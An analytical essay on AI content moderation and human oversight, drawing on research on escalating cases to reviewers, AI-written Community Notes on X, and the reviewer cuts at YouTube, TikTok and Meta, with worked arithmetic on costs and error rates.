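Platforms can also change what reviewers see. According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), people are less likely to accept an AI's recommendation uncritically if they have to decide before seeing it. Explanations can make over-reliance worse, but they help when checking the answer is much easier than working it out. For example, a reviewer can quickly verify a note that a weapon appears 42 seconds into a video, but a fluent paragraph on why a joke is really a threat may persuade them to agree without helping them check.

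### Ben Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he argues that these policies assume people can oversee algorithms well, although the evidence suggests they do it badly. People defer to algorithms that are wrong and also overrule ones that are right.

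Green thinks such rules can be harmful as well as ineffective. An agency can adopt a faulty algorithm, point to the official who approves its decisions as a safeguard, and blame that official when something goes wrong. The public gets a false sense of security. He would instead require the agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that its proposed oversight works, before adopting it.

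He has since made a similar point about online platforms. *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* (Hindi, 2025) quotes him as saying that human overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

Some overseers do catch errors. Green himself cites staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who screened reports of child abuse and neglect using a risk score and caught many of its errors. This fits the evidence that experts doing their own work are less prone to automation bias. The example shows that oversight can work, but a rule that only requires a person to be present does not ensure that it will.

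People with AI usually do better than people alone, so software can make decisions more accurate where the law requires a person to decide, as it arguably does for complaints in the EU. That is a good reason to give reviewers software, but it does not help a platform decide whether to add reviewers to software that is already more accurate than they are.

A platform can meet Green's demand for evidence more easily than most government agencies can, because it has so many cases. It could have experts rejudge a sample of escalated posts, then score both the reviewers' decisions and the software's original answers. To reliably tell 80% accuracy from 85%, it would need about 900 decisions from the reviewers and 900 from the software. A company that promises human review of difficult posts without running such a test makes the assumption that Green criticises.

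### How software chooses what to escalate

The simplest way to choose cases for review is to escalate any answer the model gives a low probability, but models can also give wrong answers a high probability.

In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained a small second model to estimate whether a language model's answer was right. Several of them work for Zefr, the company behind the video study that compared models with professional reviewers. Their language models could answer "yes", "no", "inconclusive evidence" or "inconclusive definition". The second model used three signals: the probabilities of the possible answers, the confidence score the language model wrote, and whether it had chosen an inconclusive option. If the estimated chance of a right answer was too low, the case went to a person.

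The two inconclusive options also show where to send a case. If a video is too blurred to judge, a senior reviewer can examine it. If the policy doesn't specify whether a toy gun counts as a weapon, the policy team needs to decide, and one ruling can settle every similar case.

Bachar and colleagues compared ways of choosing which of GPT-4o-mini's moderation judgements to escalate to a human reviewer. The model got 150 of about 900 judgements of English texts wrong. The best simple rule based on probabilities escalated 331 cases, and the trained predictor escalated 148. The researchers estimated the cost at $127 for trusting every answer, $132 for the simple rule and $38 for the predictor.

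The last two costs are too low, however, because of the formula behind them:

$$C = c_m M + (c_r - c_m)K + c_r N$$

Here *M* is the number of mistakes that nobody catches, *K* is the number that reviewers catch, and *N* is the number of right answers that reviewers check. A mistake costs *c<sub>m</sub>*, about 85 cents, and a review costs *c<sub>r</sub>*, about 54 cents. The formula includes the cost of a mistake only if nobody catches it, so it already accounts for the benefit of catching the others. Subtracting *c<sub>m</sub>* for each caught mistake counts that benefit twice.

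The published figures imply that both methods caught about 100 of the 150 mistakes. Without the double counting, the predictor costs about 50 × $0.85 + 148 × $0.54, or $122, and the simple rule costs more than $200. The predictor is still far better than the simple rule, but it saves only about $5 compared with having no reviewers.

A review costs 64% as much as a mistake, so even with perfect reviewers, escalation saves money only if more than 64% of the escalated answers are wrong. About 68% of the answers escalated by the predictor were wrong, compared with about 31% of those escalated by the simple rule.

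The formula also assumes that reviewers correct every mistake they see and never change a right answer to a wrong one. If reviewers were right 80% of the time, they would make about 30 mistakes on the 148 cases, compared with about 100 for GPT-4o-mini. Avoiding 70 mistakes would be worth about $59, but the reviews would cost $80.

Human review can still be worth its cost when mistakes do more harm. Bachar and colleagues based the cost of a mistake on the business a company loses when customers notice errors and leave. If each mistake did $50 of harm, avoiding 70 of them would be worth $3,500. A platform could therefore sensibly send uncertain cases of threats to reviewers and let software decide uncertain cases of spam, even if reviewers improved accuracy equally for both.

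The predictor was less reliable on the 1,500 videos from Zefr's earlier study. With GPT-4o-mini it escalated 80 cases, compared with 107 for the best simple rule, but with two smaller open models its cost was no lower than a simple rule's. It also needs labelled examples, about 3,500 in the test on texts. A platform would presumably need new examples whenever it changed its language model, since a different model makes different mistakes.

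### Community Notes with AI writers

X divides the work differently in Community Notes, a programme that leaves misleading posts up and lets users add short explanations to them. Contributors propose notes and rate one another's. An algorithm displays a note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, so one political side can't get a note displayed just by outnumbering the other.

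Community Notes used to be slow. *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments* (Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2025) reports that in the system's first four years, only 13.55% of posts with a proposed note displayed one, and those notes took an average of 26 hours to appear. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting language models write notes while people do all the rating. X began doing this in September 2025.

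In this design, the software does the laborious work of finding sources and writing a draft, but it can't publish anything by itself. People's ratings also control how many notes it may submit. According to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), X scores each AI writer by subtracting its rejected notes from its accepted ones and dividing by its total number of notes. A writer with a score of 10% may submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% may submit 500.

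Miller and colleagues, who work on the programme, report that the number of notes rated helpful each day rose by 86% in the year after AI writers joined. In June 2026, X's own AI writer produced 52% of the helpful notes while using 22% of all ratings, so it needed about a quarter as many ratings per helpful note as everyone else. It needed fewer partly because it chose promising posts and quickly deleted notes that started badly. Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker* links to a report that eight AI bots write half of the notes.

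People still contribute notes that the software doesn't. Of the posts with a helpful note, 42% had only AI notes, 30% had only human ones and the rest had both.

In a study from outside the company, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using about 108,000 ratings. Left-wing, centrist and right-wing raters all marked the AI's notes helpful more often than the human ones. The advantage was about ten percentage points among centrists and smaller towards the political extremes, especially on the right.

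Even so, X displayed only 13% of the AI's notes, compared with 18% of the human ones. The AI could not see a post until enough users had flagged it, so its notes usually came later and collected fewer ratings. The algorithm marks down notes with few ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI's notes scored slightly higher than the human ones, but the difference in how many would have qualified for display was too small to distinguish from chance.

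Both studies measure approval, and raters can approve of a note that is wrong. They might show a fluent note with plausible sources the same deference that Beck and colleagues studied. Requiring opponents to agree gives some protection, since at least one side usually has a motive to look for faults, but it also blocks accurate notes. Mohammadi and Yasseri cite a report that 74% of accurate notes on misinformation about the 2024 US election never reached users.

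Renée DiResta, who has studied election rumours for years, built an AI note writer for the 2026 midterms. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, DiResta (2026) warns that consensus has limits and points out that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate the programme. X's main writer follows the same submission rules as outsiders' writers, and its code is public. But raters can only judge proposed notes, and X's software now proposes a large share of them.

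X has also begun to combine the two roles in its Collaborative Notes. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes how an experienced contributor flags a post, AI drafts a note, and people rate it and suggest changes that the AI can use in a new version. Mohammadi and Yasseri tried the reverse, with 893 people writing notes and GPT-4 commenting on them. Participants were less inclined to engage with counterarguments than with praise or a neutral summary, but counterarguments improved the notes more. People may be more likely to keep thinking when software challenges them than when it gives them an answer.

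Community Notes is good evidence that people can keep the final say while software handles much of the process, but the same design could work for few other moderation decisions. A note effectively needs at least ten ratings before X will display it. At that rate, checking the 104 million uploads that TikTok removed in the EU in half a year would have taken more than a billion ratings. Volunteers also can't vote on suspected child abuse images or private messages, and a threat may need a response within minutes.

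## What happened when platforms cut their reviewers

YouTube lost much of its human review for several months in 2020, and TikTok and Meta have more recently cut theirs on purpose. These companies changed staffing and software together, and sometimes their rules as well, so it is harder to tell what caused the results than in an experiment that changes only who decides a case.

### YouTube in 2020

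YouTube had about 10,000 reviewers when the pandemic began. In March 2020 it sent many of them home, where they could not do all of their work, partly for privacy reasons. YouTube let its software remove many videos that a person would normally have checked first. It expected more mistakes, warning that automated systems "are not always as accurate or granular" as human reviewers, LAist reported. It also stopped giving channels strikes, the penalties that can end in a ban, for videos that only software had judged, unless it was very confident that the videos broke the rules.

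April to June was the first full quarter under this arrangement. The counts below come from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* (2020), and the percentages are calculated from them.

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Removals appealed | 166,000 (2.7%) | 325,000 (2.9%) |
| Videos reinstated | 41,000 | 161,000 |
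| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

YouTube's removals rose by 87%, from 6.1 million to 11.4 million a quarter, a little less than the "more than double" reported in its *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020). Uploaders appealed about the same share of removals as before, but they won twice as often. If 6.1 million of the second quarter's removals led to as many appeals and reinstatements as the first quarter's 6.1 million, the additional 5.3 million led to 159,000 appeals, of which 120,000, or about three in four, succeeded.

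The rise from 25% to 50% in the share of appeals that succeeded is good evidence that YouTube's removals became less accurate. Users may have uploaded more videos during lockdown, which would have increased both removals and appeals, but more uploads alone would not make appeals succeed twice as often. People also judged the appeals. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, a senior reviewer who did not make the original decision hears each one.

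It is much harder to say how many harmless videos YouTube removed. The 161,000 reinstated videos, 1.4% of removals, are roughly the minimum. If the removals that nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones, the total would be about 5.6 million. The true number is probably much lower, because people mostly appeal when they think they have done nothing wrong. But uploaders had less reason to appeal if they received no strike or if few people had watched the video. Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) reported that 42% of the removed videos had no views.

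Wrongful removals can rise after a platform cuts its reviewers even if its software has not become worse. A company can set a low threshold for flagging if a person will check the results. YouTube says that in an ordinary quarter its reviewers clear millions of videos that its systems have flagged. Suppose software flags 9 million videos and reviewers clear 3 million of them. The people who uploaded those 3 million may never know their videos were flagged. If the software removes everything it flags, those 3 million videos are wrongly removed.

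YouTube could have removed fewer videos by mistake if it had raised its thresholds for removal, but it would then have left up more videos that broke the rules. It chose to remove too much rather than too little, especially in child safety and violent extremism, where it accepted lower accuracy and removals more than tripled.

Facebook, which had also sent reviewers home, apparently made the opposite choice. Tubefilter, citing the news site Protocol, reported that Facebook's removals of suicide-related posts fell by 79%, and removals for child sexual abuse by almost half. A 79% fall in one quarter is hard to explain by a drop in how many people posted such material, though there may have been one. The two companies' experience suggests that, with the classifiers of 2020, a platform without reviewers could choose which kind of mistake to make more often, but needed reviewers to make fewer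 of both.

In September 2020 Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, told the Financial Times that the company was bringing back more reviewers. He said machines "couldn't be as precise as humans" (Tubefilter, 2020) and that trained people were needed for nuanced decisions about hate speech, medical misinformation and harassment. YouTube had said from the start that the arrangement was temporary and would cause mistakes, so "admission of failure", the description used in an article from The Verge reprinted by MyJoyOnline, seems too strong. Mohan also defended the software's speed, saying that more than 80% of the removed videos had fewer than ten views when they came down.

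The classifiers used in 2020 learned from reviewers' labels and could not read a written policy, so their failure is weak evidence about the models of 2026. The problem with thresholds is more relevant today, because a newer model may also work well while people check what it flags, then remove too much once that checking stops.

### TikTok's cuts in 2025 and 2026

TikTok announced plans in August 2025 to lay off hundreds of moderators in London, according to *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026). It was also cutting jobs in South and South-East Asia. In Germany, 50 of TikTok's nearly 150 moderators threatened to strike over planned layoffs, according to *AI is replacing online moderators, but it's bad at the job*, a Bloomberg report published in The Star in September 2025. A year earlier, Reuters had reported plans to cut hundreds of moderation jobs in Malaysia.

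The company told Bloomberg that it was "concentrating our operations in fewer locations globally" with the help of new technology. Some of the work may therefore have moved to moderators in other offices, so the number of jobs lost in London is not a measure of how much work software took over.

TikTok also points to its existing automation. Elton reports that the company removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them automatically. People therefore removed at most about 5.6 million, or 62,000 a day. If each moderator made 500 decisions a day, about 125 on duty could handle that number, fewer than TikTok planned to lay off in London alone. Moderators must spend most of their time on other work, presumably clearing videos that the software has flagged, hearing appeals and labelling.

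The 97% figure would rise if TikTok dismissed its moderators and changed nothing else. If software removes 97 bad videos and moderators remove another three, dismissing the moderators would raise the software's share of removals to 100% but leave those three videos up.

TikTok gave better evidence of a benefit when it told Bloomberg that its moderators had removed 60% fewer shocking or graphic videos because software was taking on more of them. If software is the reason, automation has spared moderators some of the material most likely to harm them, but a smaller workforce would also remove fewer such videos.

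The workers' main objection is that the software is not ready. Lynda Ouazar, who moderated for TikTok for three years, told Elton that people protect the public from whatever the software misses. Bloomberg interviewed 13 moderators at various companies, and all but one said their AI tools made the job harder. Kevin, a pseudonym for a contractor who screens TikTok videos from sub-Saharan Africa, estimated that the AI failed up to 70% of the time. In one video it marked a car's fuel gauge instead of the speedometer, which read 200 kilometres an hour. It also judged a young child to be 17. A moderator of Dutch videos said the AI could not follow Flemish dialects.

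Kevin's 70% is a personal estimate, and even if it is accurate, it may not describe the software as a whole, because moderators mostly see the cases that are hard for software. Suppose software decides 950 of 1,000 videos by itself and gets 98% of them right, then passes the other 50 to Kevin with a suggestion that is wrong 70% of the time. It makes 19 mistakes in the first group and 35 in the second, so it is right about nearly 95% of the videos. Kevin sees only the second group and would reasonably call the software useless. His experience is better evidence that TikTok needed people for the cases in his queue than that it needed them for the rest.

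The moderators also described how they were training the software. Kevin had to answer questions about a video of a fight, such as whether someone raised a hand, how fast it came down, and whether there was blood. His colleagues often received the same clip, which he took as a sign that the company was using their answers as training data. Another Nigerian moderator, whom Bloomberg calls Peter, reported slurs that the AI had missed. His company's system later began to catch some of them by itself, including a derogatory Hausa word for marginalised groups, and he concluded that the company would soon stop needing him.

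Peter's account fits both sides of the dispute over training, since the software needed someone who knew Hausa to point out the word, but no longer needed that help once it had learned the word. Other moderators told Bloomberg that adults trying to groom children switch to innocuous phrases such as "Let's party", and put Xs between the letters once a platform starts catching the phrase. The moderators thought these users learned faster than the AI.

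Child-safety specialists have objected too. Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection told Bloomberg that using AI to cut safety staff would make platforms less safe overall. In response to such criticism, TikTok said it sets "firm quality benchmarks" for new technology before using it, and that its moderators now focus on rarer cases that need more context. It gave no figures for those benchmarks.

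The evidence so far shows that TikTok can keep removing an enormous number of videos with fewer moderators, but not whether users now see more harmful videos. Testing either side's claim would require TikTok to publish how often viewers in each language saw violating videos before and after the cuts.

European reporting rules make staffing cuts visible. X reported 1,486 EU moderators under the Digital Services Act, about half as many as in 2023, according to The Star.

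### How fast Meta moved

Meta changed its rules before it replaced many reviewers with language models. In January 2025 it began allowing more speech and using its automated systems mainly to find serious violations such as drugs and fraud, because scanning for everything had "resulted in too many mistakes". That April, its contractor Telus cut more than 2,000 jobs in Barcelona. Comparing Meta's moderation in 2024 and 2026 would therefore mix the effects of looser rules, fewer people and better models.

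In December 2025 Meta said it would move to more advanced models "over the next few years". It repeated that timetable in March 2026 and said it would also rely less on outside vendors. These include Accenture, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). In May it announced 8,000 job cuts, some of them in platform safety teams, as APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* (2026) describes.

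By late June, language models had replaced about half of Meta's requests for human review, people familiar with the plan told the Financial Times. They expected the share to pass 90% for some types of content by the end of the year.

Reports of that article give different dates for when the first half moved. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* says 2025. *Facebook прискорює заміну людської модерації штучним інтелектом*, from the Ukrainian business news site Економічна правда, and a report from 凤凰网科技, both published on 25 June 2026, say "this year". Meta's own announcements also suggest 2026, since in December 2025 the company was still describing tests of the new models and a future transition.

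Half of the requests is not half of all moderation, because older software already decided most cases without asking anyone. Nor is it necessarily half of the reviewers' work. Suppose 500 of every 1,000 requests are easy and take 20 seconds each, while the other 500 are hard and take 80 seconds. If software takes over the easy ones, the reviewers lose half of their cases but only a fifth of their work:

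$$\frac{500 \times 20}{500 \times 20 + 500 \times 80} = 0.2$$

If a manager then dismissed half the reviewers, each remaining one would have 60% more work, all of it hard. Whether Meta did anything like this depends on which requests it automated first, but a company that cuts staff in proportion to the number of cases could easily make this mistake.

Meta trained the new models partly on past appeal decisions by the reviewers they are replacing, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). This gives some support to the claim that moderation software still has to learn from human judgements, even though it can now read a policy. But Meta already had those decisions and could keep using them after the reviewers left.

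Appeals are a sensible source of training examples because somebody has challenged the first decision and a person has reconsidered it. But the sample is skewed, since users mostly appeal the removal of their own posts. A model trained mainly on appeals would have many examples of harmless posts that Meta had wrongly removed and few of violations that Meta had missed. People have usually decided appeals at Meta. If that continued, Meta could keep collecting such examples even after software took over the queue.

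### Meta's test results

The results Meta published in March 2026 were mostly about fraud and security. Its new systems found 5,000 phishing attempts a day that no review team had caught. In another case, software detected an account takeover from the combination of a login from a new place, a new password and edits to the profile, each of which a reviewer might have thought harmless. After a broader test, views of advertisements with scams and other serious violations fell by 7%.

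User reports about the most impersonated celebrities fell by more than 80%. This is one of the more reliable results because it does not depend on Meta's own labels, though people may also have reported less for other reasons.

Software may well be better than people at these largely factual checks, but the results are much weaker evidence of how well it judges satire, threats or reclaimed slurs.

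Meta later reported more broadly that its language models, on average, made 13% fewer mistakes than people when acting on violations and found 10% more real violations. The size of this improvement depends on how well the reviewers were doing, which Meta did not say. For example, if reviewers find 800 of 1,000 posts that break the rules, software that finds 10% more will find 880, cutting the number missed by 40%, from 200 to 120. If reviewers find only 500, the software will find 550, cutting the number missed by just 10%.

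Meta also didn't say in its statement how many cases the tests covered, which languages they were in, or who decided which answers were right. It didn't specify which people the models had outperformed, so those people may have been contractors working quickly rather than specialists.

The figures may also describe a model that Meta no longer uses. In June, Meta gave the Financial Times both numbers as the result of tests since March. According to heise, it had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and had just told employees to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. In November, Meta gave the Guardian the same 13% and 10% as the result of its "latest tests". If Meta had completed the switch by then, the two models might have scored identically, but Meta was more likely repeating the older figures.

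### What Meta's employees described

Some Meta employees were already worried in June. According to The Decoder, one told the Financial Times that the models still removed harmless posts or quietly hid them from other users, and that there was too little oversight for such a fast rollout. People inside Meta also criticized how the company measured the models' performance, but Meta rejected that criticism.

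The complaints were more detailed by 25 November, when the Guardian published interviews with Meta employees. The employees described "skeleton teams" after layoffs had cut some groups by half or two-thirds, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), a summary by the news site bdnews24.com. They said the software handled nuance poorly, especially outside English, and removed legitimate posts. Harrison Dupré relates that one had repeatedly tried to contact certain teams about a problem before finding that they no longer existed. Another said even someone who knew a person at Meta would now find it hard to reach anybody able to help with a complicated case.

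These employees are in a good position to know whether a team still exists, but less so to know the overall error rate, because the cases that reach them are the ones that went wrong. Fear for their jobs may also bias them against the software, and a company that is saving billions of dollars may be biased in its favor.

Meta's averages and its employees' complaints could both be accurate. Suppose that reviewers make mistakes equally often in every language, and that 90% of decisions concern languages that the software handles well, where it makes 20% fewer mistakes than they do. In the other 10%, it makes 50% more. Relative to the reviewers, its mistakes overall are

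$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 1.5 = 0.87$$

which is 13% fewer, exactly as Meta reports. Users who write in the less fortunate languages would still be much worse off than before.

Problems with appeals could produce a similar result. Suppose reviewers wrongly remove 100 posts and users get 40 back on appeal, leaving 60 down. Software that makes 13% fewer mistakes would wrongly remove 87. But if fewer people are left to hear appeals and users get only 20 back, 67 stay down. The platform would then treat its users worse overall, even though the software made better first decisions. Meta told the Guardian that people can appeal if they think it has made a mistake, but its reply did not address how well appeals work.

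Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times as many per month. But the group can count only the cases it hears about, and more people may have come to it as it became better known. Some of the accounts may also have broken the rules. The rise is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show how often Meta takes down accounts by mistake. Meta's published precision was above 90% on both Facebook and Instagram in the first half of 2026 and shows no sign of a collapse, though a few hundred mistaken takedowns would hardly change it.

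Some complaints are about platforms removing too little. Harrison Dupré's colleagues at the technology site Futurism found AI-generated videos of child abuse that Meta left up even after users had reported them. Such examples show that serious failures happen, but not that replacing reviewers caused them. Meta's reviewers also missed things, and it is unclear whether software or a person rejected the reports.

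After Elon Musk bought X in 2022, the company cut much of its safety staff. Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate found that the use of slurs for gay men rose by 58% and slurs for transgender people by 62%. But X had also let banned accounts return, as APC notes, so fewer reviewers may explain only part of the increase. Meta's 2026 rollout is somewhat easier to interpret, because Meta said in March that its rules were not changing as part of the move to AI.

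The most useful new evidence would be Meta's error rates for each language before and after it replaced the reviewers. EU law requires the company to report accuracy for each official EU language, so outsiders may be able to check the employees' complaint for Polish or Greek. The law doesn't require the same figures for Bengali or Hausa. APC fears that weaker moderation will do the most harm in South Asia and other parts of the Global South, where online abuse has already led to violence offline.
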